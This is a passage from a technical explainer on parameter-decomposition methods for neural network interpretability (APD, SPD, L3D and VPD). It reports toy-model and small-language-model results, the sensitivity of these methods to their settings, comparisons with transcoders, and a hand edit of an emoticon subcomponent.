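4. Adjust the components slightly to lower the total loss.

The total loss has three terms:

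loss = faithfulness loss + β·minimality loss + α·simplicity loss.

The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the sum of all components and θ. The minimality loss is the difference between the two outputs in step 3, so it trains the few components that remain to reproduce the whole network's output. It doesn't include the number of components, because k already fixes their average number.

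The simplicity loss should penalise rank, but rank changes only in whole steps, so gradient descent cannot lower it directly. APD instead penalises the sum of the singular values of the matrices in each active component, with each value raised to a power p. With p = 0.9, a matrix with singular values 1 and 0 has a penalty of 1. A matrix of the same overall size with singular values 0.71 and 0.71 has a penalty of about 1.46, so training tends to concentrate each matrix in few directions.

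APD treats the biases as one extra component that is always active, instead of dividing them. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also trained the kept components to reproduce activations inside the network, because components might otherwise reach the right output by a different computation.

### What APD found in toy models

In the model with five features, APD found one component for each column of W. Braun and colleagues paired each column with the component closest to it in direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.998, so the directions were almost exactly right, but the components were too short, at 0.893 times the length of the columns on average. For a larger model with 40 features in ten dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the length ratio was 0.935.

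The components still added up to W, so whatever was missing from one component must have been in others. Braun and colleagues suspect that interference caused this shrinkage. The components are trained to reproduce the network's output, including mistakes like the one with features 1 and 3, which may give each component a little of the other features' columns. Bushnaq and colleagues' later method raised the length ratio in the smaller model to 0.993, so the shrinkage came from APD, not the network.

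A second test used a network that appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons. It received 100 inputs, each zero 99% of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. For each input xᵢ, it had to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A residual connection carried the xᵢ, but a layer of 50 neurons had to compute the 100 ReLU functions. A simple solution would compute 50 of the functions, with one neuron for each, and ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower error than this solution and used several neurons for each function.

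Braun and colleagues started APD with 130 components, because some become permanently inactive during training. APD found components for all 100 functions, and each used much the same neurons as the original network did for that function. Dividing the network by neurons could not have produced this result.

To check that the components were separable, they ablated half of them at random. With only input 42 switched on, the output hardly changed in 10,000 trials that kept the component for that input, but it changed substantially when that component was ablated. On ordinary inputs, the error stayed fairly low if the components for the active inputs remained and rose sharply if they were removed. This is close to the evidence that premise 3 requires, because removing a component harmed its own function and mostly left the others intact.

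Some components also helped compute a second function, and ablating those components caused large errors when that function was needed.

In a third test, Braun and colleagues split the 50 neurons between two layers. APD again found components for individual functions, and many of these components used neurons in both layers. A method that treats each layer separately would have split each of those functions into two parts. However, more of the components served two functions than in the one-layer network.

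### Sensitivity to settings

Many of these faults depend on k, the average number of components that APD keeps for each input. The 100-function network has an average of one active function per input. When Braun and colleagues set k to 1.28, APD usually kept more components than there were active functions, and it spread some functions over several components. With k = 1, it split fewer functions, but more components each fully computed two functions.

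They could largely avoid both faults in the two-layer network by limiting each component to rank one in each matrix. This restriction suits a network whose functions are all expected to have that form, but would not be a safe assumption for a network with unknown parts.

The choice of k may also have led to a wrong division. APD divided the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream into about 100 parts, one for each function. Bushnaq and colleagues think that this matrix is a single part of rank 50, which every function uses, and that APD split it because k was poorly chosen. A rough calculation supports them. Each input needs an average of one part for its active functions, and the roughly 63% of inputs with at least one active function would also need the shared part. The average would then be 1.63 parts per input, more than the 1.28 that APD could keep.

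The dispute also shows that the "ground truth" for this network was partly what researchers expected. Bushnaq and colleagues were at first unsure which of the two answers was right, and settled on the shared part after seeing their new method's results.

The settings varied considerably between experiments. The table lists the weight of each loss, the value of k and the average number of features or functions present in an input:

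| Network | Faithfulness | Minimality | Simplicity | k | Present per input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 1 | 10 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 functions, one layer | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.28 | 1 |
| 100 functions, two layers | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1.28 | 1 |
| 4 functions, weights set by hand | 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.2 |

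Braun and colleagues report that the weights given to the losses strongly affect the result and that finding the correct solution often took extensive tuning. The hardest case was the last network in the table, whose designers had given each of four functions its own ten neurons. In the best example from many runs, APD separated the functions only roughly. With a toy model, researchers can adjust the settings until the expected parts appear, but they can't do this with a language model.

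The problem may be smaller in larger networks. Braun and colleagues had less trouble with settings in their larger toy models, and they suspect that heavy interference in very small spaces makes the small ones unusually difficult.

### Did the network compute 100 functions?

Later work casts doubt on what the 100-function network had learned. Braun and colleagues had called its behaviour "compressed computation" because they could not establish whether it was computation in superposition. In computation in superposition, a layer computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, relying on only a few of the functions being needed at once.

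Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the network's low error to a side effect of its design. The network stores its 100 inputs along random directions in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions. These directions are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles, so a little of each input leaks into the outputs for the others. The 50 neurons can lower the error by cancelling some of this leakage. They are therefore in effect trained to compute ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the correction for the leaks.

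If the neurons compute 50 functions perfectly and ignore the other 50, the average error without leakage is 0.083. An ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, because ReLU(x)² averages 1/3 for positive x and is zero for negative x. Averaging over all the functions halves this, since the 50 computed functions have no error.

When Bhagat and colleagues removed M, the network's error on sparse inputs no longer fell below 0.083. Increasing M lowered the error, up to a point. The error of a network trained with M also returned to 0.083 as soon as they continued training it without M. The low error therefore came from correcting the leaks, which is a linear task, not from computing 100 nonlinear functions with 50 neurons.

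A small change to the training does seem to produce such a network. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, and with it the leakage, and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of the error instead of the square, which penalises large errors more heavily. Suppose a network can either compute one of two functions perfectly and ignore the other, with errors of 0 and 1, or compute both poorly, with errors of 0.8 each. Ignoring one function gives the lower total if the errors are squared (1 against 1.28), but computing both poorly gives the lower total if they are raised to the fourth power (0.82 against 1).

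With the squared error, their network learned half of the functions and ignored the rest. With the fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was less than one-twentieth that of the best solution without superposition. Each function used five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 functions. The set of active neurons identified the function. When the researchers moved the activations for one function onto another function's equally large set of neurons, the network's strongest output was always the one for the second function.

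APD's ablation test is still valid after these findings, because it concerns the network as it is, whatever it computes. But the test no longer shows that APD can separate nonlinear functions that share neurons. The researchers expected 100 components based on the task they had set, but the network had partly learned a different one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test APD and its successor on their own network. This should be a fairer test because they know much more about how that network works.

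### Are there parts to find?

Even if a network has mechanisms, APD can find them only if they add up in parameter space, so that ablating the unused ones leaves the output unchanged. Braun and colleagues call this the assumption of parameter linearity and say that only experiments can show whether it holds for real networks. Theoretical designs for computing many functions in superposition satisfy it approximately. The network trained by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim is similar, but not identical, to one of these designs. However, its task consists of 100 independent functions, so the network was likely to have separate parts, while predicting text may not divide so neatly into independent functions.

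APD would produce components for any network, so the existence of components does not show that a network divides into parts. In network B, where every input uses its own random set of neurons, training would still end with a list of vectors that add up to θ. The failure would show up as a large remaining error when only a few components are active, or as damage from ablating components that were supposedly unused.

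Another objection is that rank depends on how a network is arranged into layers. A function computed in one layer might need one direction in the layer's input matrix and one in its output matrix, for a total rank of two. The same function spread over two such layers would have a total rank of four, so APD would treat it as more complex. Braun and colleagues acknowledge this bias and suspect that it contributed to the errors in the network with hand-set weights, where some weights that were alone in a layer ended up in the wrong component. The results with two layers show that APD can sometimes overcome the bias, but functions spread over many layers would be harder to find.

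They would prefer a measure of simplicity that does not depend on layers. One speculative candidate is a version of the local learning coefficient, which measures how freely the parameters can change without affecting the network's performance. Nobody has yet shown that it would work for this purpose.

Even with a better measure, the criteria can conflict. Making components simpler may mean that an input needs more of them, and Bushnaq and colleagues accept that someone has to decide how much each criterion matters. Two researchers with different priorities could then divide the same network differently without either making a mistake. If the main components stayed the same over a wide range of priorities, that would be good evidence that they reflect the network's structure rather than the researcher's choices. APD gave the expected answer in only a narrow range of settings, so it could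 not provide this evidence.

Storage is a more practical obstacle for APD, because each component is as large as the network. For the language model with 28 million weights, 10,000 components would require 280 billion numbers. A rank-one piece of a single matrix is much smaller. A matrix that connects 768 dimensions to 3,072 neurons has about 2.4 million weights, but a rank-one piece of it can be stored as only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers. Apollo Research therefore proposed dividing each matrix into rank-one pieces and then grouping them into larger components. Limiting the rank had also tended to make APD more stable.

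## Parts found in language models by testing ablations

APD's components were too large for a language model, and its results depended heavily on k, the average number of components it kept for each input. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in June 2025, avoids both problems. It divides each weight matrix into small pieces and learns how many of them each input needs. During training, it ablates pieces by random amounts to test whether an input needs them. A 2026 successor searches for the most harmful ablations instead, and it has divided all the layers of a small language model.

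### Random ablations

SPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of C rank-one matrices, called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads one direction v and writes one direction u. Unlike singular value decomposition, SPD can use more subcomponents than the rank of W, so every feature in a superposed layer can have its own subcomponent.

On each input, every subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that ablating the subcomponent would change the output, and a value of 0 means that one can ablate it fully or partly without any effect. SPD trains a small network for each subcomponent to predict g from v·a, where a is the list of activations that the matrix receives. It then multiplies the subcomponent by the mask

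m = g + (1 − g)·r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g = 1, the mask is always 1. If g = 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, and if g = 0.6, it lies between 0.6 and 1.

In each training step, SPD runs the network with the masked subcomponents and penalises any difference from the original output. SPD draws new values of r in every step, so training covers many combinations of ablations. A second loss does the same with only one matrix masked at a time, which gives a less noisy signal.

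SPD could satisfy these losses by setting every g to 1, so it also penalises the sum of |g|ᵖ over all subcomponents. Suppose one subcomponent contributes 4 to an output, the loss is the squared error, and the penalty is g. The average error from random masks is 16(1 − g)²/3, and the sum of this error and the penalty is lowest at g = 0.91. For a subcomponent that contributes only 0.1, the sum is lowest at g = 0. Random masks also detect a pair of neurons that cancel each other, because they rarely shrink both by the same amount.

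As in APD, a further loss makes the subcomponents add up to the original weights. SPD doesn't need a separate loss for simplicity, because each subcomponent has rank one and belongs to a single matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues report that SPD recovered the expected parts in all of APD's toy models and in two harder ones.

### Why unused parts must be removable in any combination

Removing all the unimportant parts at once would be a simpler test than applying random masks, but a lookup table with one invented component for each training example would pass it.

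Suppose a network has parameter vector θ and 1,001 training examples, and each example gets its own component. To keep the arithmetic simple, each of these components is a copy of θ. A leftover component of −1,000θ makes all the components sum to θ. On any example, keeping only that example's component leaves exactly θ, so one component reproduces the network's output exactly.

The trick fails under random masks. The example's own copy stays on, the other 1,000 copies add about 500θ in total, and the leftover subtracts a random fraction of 1,000θ. If the leftover's mask is 0.3, the weights come to θ + 500θ − 300θ = 201θ, which ruins the output. Bushnaq and colleagues make the same argument with invented components that are different low-rank vectors instead of copies of θ.

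Random masks discourage feature splitting in the same way. When a mechanism is split into many narrow versions, a random mask leaves many of them partly on at once, so their combined output is too large and points in the wrong direction.

### Decomposing gradients

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, had tried a different approach two months before SPD. Their method, L3D, divides gradients instead of the parameters themselves:

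1. Take an input and the network's output on another, randomly chosen input. Measure how far apart the two outputs are.
2. Calculate the gradient of this distance with respect to all the parameters.
3. Rewrite the gradient as a combination of learned directions in parameter space, and keep only the directions with the largest coefficients, for example the top 10%.
4. Adjust the directions so that the few that remain reproduce the gradient as closely as possible.

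On the toy model with five features in two dimensions, L3D found one direction in parameter space for each feature. The reconstructed gradients had an error of 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between features. Moving the parameters along one direction mainly changed the output for the corresponding feature, and moving them far enough switched that feature off.

These directions don't have to add up to θ, so L3D shows where a network is sensitive without dividing it into parts. A gradient also describes only small changes. If either of two parts can do the whole job alone, the gradient for both can be zero, and L3D would miss them. Chrisman and colleagues argue that local measurements have predicted larger changes well in existing models, but acknowledge that switching off a computation is less straightforward in more complicated networks. They describe their L3D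 results on a transformer and an image network as preliminary.

### A toy transformer and two sentences

SPD's first version predicted the importance of a subcomponent from the activations at one position, which is a problem for text. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". The second "bank" probably matters more to "manager" than the first does, but a function that ignores the rest of the sentence may not distinguish the two. Christensen and Riggs therefore added a small attention layer to the networks that predict importance.

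The first test of this was on a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. In its task, a special token appears once at a random place and again at the end, and the model has to output the token that followed the special token's first appearance. The model first has to store, at the position right after that appearance, which token came before. At the final position, it then has to find that earlier position and copy the token there.

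SPD found this structure. Five of the six matrices it divided had one active subcomponent each. The sixth, the second layer's value matrix, had 11, of which about five were active at a time. This matrix has to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens, which probably requires more than one direction.

Christensen and Riggs then applied SPD to GPT-2 small, using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active subcomponents. Two in the first feed-forward layer were active only on parts of Bryant's name, and one was active only on "Woods". Suppressing these directions in the original model made it much less likely to predict the correct sport and had little effect on unrelated examples. The model could still name Tiger Woods when they asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

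This suggests that a fact can depend on a few directions in the weights, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 stores the fact there. Christensen and Riggs cite earlier work in which researchers could edit a fact somewhere the model did not store it. Two sentences also leave most of the network's weights unused, so SPD can write a new, shorter computation into them. To discourage this, Christensen and Riggs masked a random selection of layers at a time, so that no subcomponent could depend on the others being present in their decomposed form.

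Bushnaq and colleagues suggest working with chosen texts to study one kind of behaviour using less computation, since the method would need to find only the subcomponents relevant to those texts. However, two sentences are too few to show whether the same parts recur across many inputs.

### Ablations chosen to do the most damage

Bushnaq and colleagues tested recurrence on a much larger sample in April 2026. Their language model has four layers and 67 million parameters. They divided 24 of its matrices, which contain 28 million weights. Their new method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), keeps SPD's random masks and adds two losses.

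The first addition is an adversary that chooses the masks. It repeatedly adjusts the values of r to make the output worse, keeping each between 0 and 1. It can change only the masks of unimportant subcomponents, because the others are fixed at 1. It makes three adjustments per training step, and each step starts from the values left by the previous one.

Random masks miss some faults because small effects average out. Suppose 10,000 subcomponents count as unimportant on an input, and half of them each raise a token's score by 0.01 while the other half each lower it by 0.01. With everything switched on, the changes cancel. Random masks typically shift the score by about 0.3, but an adversary that removes only the subcomponents that lower the score shifts it by 50. Bushnaq and colleagues found that when training didn't include an adversary, harmful masks could make the model's reconstruction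 of its own output worse than random.

The second addition is a penalty on frequent use. Even a rank-one matrix can combine two jobs. In earlier runs, some subcomponents seemed to do one thing when the activations pointed strongly along their reading direction and another when the activations pointed the opposite way. SPD does not favor separating such jobs, because splitting a subcomponent that is important at 100 positions into two that are each important at 50 leaves the total importance at 100.

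VPD adds a penalty of s·log₂(1 + s), where s is a subcomponent's total importance over a batch. For s = 100, the penalty is 666. Splitting that subcomponent into two with s = 50 each lowers the total to 567. But if the original subcomponent does only one job, both halves are needed at all 100 positions, and the total doubles to 1,332. Splitting therefore lowers the penalty only when a subcomponent does several jobs that occur at different positions. Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that this is the best formula.

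VPD also uses one large transformer to predict importance, in place of the many small networks. This transformer takes as input the activations entering all 24 matrices, and it can use both earlier and later positions in the text. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, 19 times as many as the weights it helps to divide. VPD can therefore identify which subcomponents matter at a position, but it does not provide a short rule for when each one matters, so researchers still have to infer that rule from examples.

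### How many parts a position uses

VPD left most of its 38,912 subcomponents idle. The table shows how many in each layer were alive (with an average importance above one in a million) and how many had an importance above 0 at an average position:

| Layer | Available | Alive | Used per position | Share of alive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
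| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

Each position may use more than 2.1% of the weights, because a rank-one matrix can change every entry of the matrix it belongs to. For example, a subcomponent that writes (1, 2) and reads (3, 1) is the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), which has no zeros. The 205 subcomponents could therefore involve all 28 million weights.

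Comparing the number of subcomponents with the rank of the matrices gives a measure that doesn't depend on how many subcomponents the method kept alive. Each of the 24 matrices has a rank of at most 768, for a total of 18,432. The 205 subcomponents needed at an average position have a total rank of at most 205, or 1.1% of that maximum.

Some of this reduction is the same for every input. In layer 1, the query matrix has only 15 living subcomponents, whose sum has a rank of at most 15, while a trained matrix of this size usually has a rank close to 768. If the decomposition is right, most of the query matrix almost never matters and could be deleted permanently, which makes it static redundancy. Sparse use is the part of the reduction that varies between inputs, as in layer 3, where an input uses 92 of 3,472 subcomponents.

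### What the model loses

These small numbers have a cost, because the model predicts text less well when it uses only the important subcomponents. The table shows the loss with different masks. The last column gives the share of its training after which the original model had reached the same loss:

| Subcomponents used | Loss | Training compute recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
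| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 raises perplexity from about 15.0 to 18.9. The selected subcomponents predict text as well as the original model did after 11.8% of its training. This measure is harsh because the last part of training brings only small improvements, so an increase in loss of only 0.01 counts as losing 18% of the compute. Still, the difference is large enough to conclude that the 205 subcomponents leave out some of what the model learned.

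The adversarial results are much worse. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the original and masked predictions, which is 0 if they are identical. The adversary could change only subcomponents that the method had marked as at least partly unimportant:

| Adjustments by the adversary | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

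A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 adjustments the masked model does far worse than this baseline. The model therefore needs some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness is too much to demand, because an adversary can add up tiny effects like the 10,000 in the example above. They suggest requiring robustness only to ablations that someone might realistically perform. For instance, someone trying to remove the model's knowledge of biology would ablate subcomponents that matter in biology texts, and these are unlikely to be exactly the combination that ruins a text about something else.

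This is a sensible standard for editing a model, but it doesn't fully explain the figures in the table. The adversary already had to use the same values of r for all 128 texts in a batch, which was meant to stop it exploiting noise in a single text. Either 128 texts were too few or the decomposition has systematic faults. Applying the harmful masks to new texts would help decide between these explanations, since masks fitted to noise should do much less damage there. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and expect a better adversary in training to improve it.

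The proposed standard also requires a collection of realistic ablations with measured side effects. Until researchers have one, the results support only the claim that the unimportant subcomponents can be removed in most combinations but not all, which is weaker than what the method is meant to establish.

### Small circuits that leave out most of the computation

A few hundred subcomponents are still too many to study at once, so Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the ones that matter to a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They ran two searches for a small set of subcomponents that predicts "her". The first required only that the set work when all other subcomponents were removed. The second also required it to work with random and adversarial masks on the others.

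| Search | Subcomponents in the set | Probability of "her" with the set alone | With adversarial masks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set has to work alone | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| Set also has to resist other masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents are easy to interpret. Four carry information about gender from "princess" to the next position, and two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. Ablating one of the four in the full model changes the model's top prediction to "his". But the six do better alone than the full model does, which suggests that the set leaves something out. The full model also contains subcomponents that favour other words, and the six cannot outweigh them.

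A second case shows more directly why the stricter search is better. In a text with an open angle bracket, the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing the second attention layer's output at that position lowers this to 0.015, so the layer is necessary. When the researchers removed the layer's subcomponents from their larger set and simply ablated everything outside the set, the probability stayed near 1. With adversarial masks, it was 0.021, close to the full model's 0.015.

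Many earlier studies identify circuits by keeping a few units and removing the rest. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, those circuits probably have the same fault as the set of six. This objection only partly applies to the masks that Csordás and colleagues trained for addition, because inverting the masks removed the selected weights and showed that they were necessary.

The princess example also gives some evidence that subcomponents recur. For "The prince lost", the stricter search found 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the princess sentence, at the same positions. A large overlap is expected because the sentences differ by only one word, but the differences also make sense, since the subcomponents that carry femaleness are absent for the prince. When the model processed the princess sentence with only the six subcomponents from the small prince circuit, it predicted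 "his", so the male pronoun may be its default.

### Parts that span attention heads

VPD divides an attention layer's query, key, value and output matrices without separating the heads. In layer 1, these matrices have 15, 48, 226 and 97 living subcomponents, and most of them have weights in several heads. Because nothing in the method encourages a subcomponent to stay within one head, this spread alone is weak evidence, and ablation is more informative.

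Like many language models, this one has a head that attends mostly to the previous token. VPD attributes this behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, which matter at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Ablating any other query subcomponent had no visible effect. The computation therefore appears to be shared between heads, and dividing the layer by heads would have split it.

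These two subcomponents do a distinct job, but nearly every input uses them. A method that accepted only rarely used parts would have missed them or divided them artificially.

Other subcomponents are more selective. One attention-key subcomponent matters at about 16% of positions, mainly on punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together with the same always-active query subcomponent, it directs attention to recent boundaries in the text. Another query subcomponent responds to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it usually matters only after words such as "it" or "there", as in "there is". After "he" or "she", the activations still point along its reading direction, but no matching key is present, and the subcomponent has little effect.

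In this last case, two subcomponents in different matrices do the job together. Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents into larger components, but their method covers only those that matter at the same position. A query and its key often act at different positions, so the method can miss such pairs.

### The same number of parts, but not the same parts

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the VPD decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available. The number active at least once in a million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and reconstruction quality hardly changed. If the narrow parts were artifacts of fitting the data, more of them should have appeared when more subcomponents were available.

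Researchers compared VPD with transcoders, which are much wider layers trained to imitate a feed-forward layer's output without using its weights. Only a few of a transcoder's features are active at a time. The number of active features grew almost in proportion to the number available, a sign of feature splitting. In one comparison, 57.0% of the features in a small set of transcoders had more than one close match in a set eight times as large. For VPD, only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one match in the largest.

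The flat count is good evidence that VPD does not keep splitting parts. The 2.7% is less convincing, because subcomponents with no match also lower this percentage, and there may be many of them. Two subcomponents counted as a match if the cosine similarity of their writing directions was above 0.5. Across several VPD runs with different random starting points, the average similarity between a subcomponent's writing direction and its closest counterpart in another run was 0.48, below that cutoff.

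| Method | Average similarity to the closest counterpart in another run |
| --- | --- |
| VPD, writing directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, reading directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD before training, whole subcomponents | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained layer by layer | 0.81 |

Whole subcomponents agree less because they have to match in both directions. A similarity of 0.28 is far above the starting value, so the runs have something in common, but they don't produce the same list of parts.

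Bushnaq and colleagues respond that there may be no single correct list. Networks are highly redundant, and many divisions could be equally faithful to the computation. If so, a description of one subcomponent may hold only for the run that produced it. A finding such as the shared previous-token behaviour would be better supported if it also appeared in other runs, even with somewhat different subcomponents.

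The higher agreement between ordinary transcoders doesn't prove that their features are closer to the network's real parts. These transcoders learn to reproduce activations, so they could find the same patterns in the data from run to run even if the network doesn't use those patterns.

### A fairer comparison with transcoders

When each method is trained in its usual way, VPD gives a better trade-off than transcoders between the number of active parts and the increase in loss. This holds whether one counts active parts per matrix, active parts per feed-forward layer, or the numbers stored in the active parts. But VPD is trained to reproduce the model's final output, whereas transcoders are usually trained to reproduce the output of one layer at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also trained transcoders on the final output.

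They did this in two settings. In the clean setting, each transcoder receives the original model's activations. In the other, it receives activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. The table gives the increase in loss when all four feed-forward layers are replaced:

| Method | Tested in its training setting | Tested in the other setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per-layer transcoders, clean setting | as low as 0.18 | about 2.9–3.5 |
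| Per-layer transcoders, setting with errors | as low as 0.32 | about 1.6–2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 in both settings | |

VPD is no more accurate than transcoders trained on the same objective and tested in the setting they were trained in. In the other setting, these transcoders fail badly, while VPD does about equally well in both. This is probably because the transcoders learned to correct for a particular pattern of errors, which the original layers don't do. VPD uses the original model's weights, and its training already includes many kinds of partial ablation.

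Bushnaq and colleagues also tested how easy the parts are to interpret. They gave a language model several texts on which a part was active and one on which it was not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Subcomponents with an importance above 0.1 scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than those trained on the final output. VPD's parts are not clearly easier to understand than those of ordinary transcoders. Their advantage is that they are pieces of the actual weights, so researchers can edit them directly.

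### Editing one part by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues tried such an edit on emoticons. They found six subcomponents in one feed-forward matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but not to the same character elsewhere. They changed the writing direction of one subcomponent so that it strongly favoured the letter "o", and the model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

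As a baseline, they fine-tuned the same matrix with LoRA, a common method that adds a small low-rank correction to the weights. They trained it to predict "o" after the first character and penalised changes to the 20 tokens on either side. With only ten training examples, LoRA disturbed the nearby tokens less than the hand edit did but had larger side effects on other text. With 947 examples, it did better than the hand edit on both measures.

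The researchers used VPD's subcomponent to find LoRA's training examples, which somewhat favours LoRA in the comparison. They also chose the task because the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents for it, which favours VPD. The hand edit was the first technique they tried, and the layer after the edited one may have caused some of its side effects. For now, this kind of edit is most promising when there are too few labelled examples to train a good LoRA, or when someone needs to know exactly what changed in the weights.
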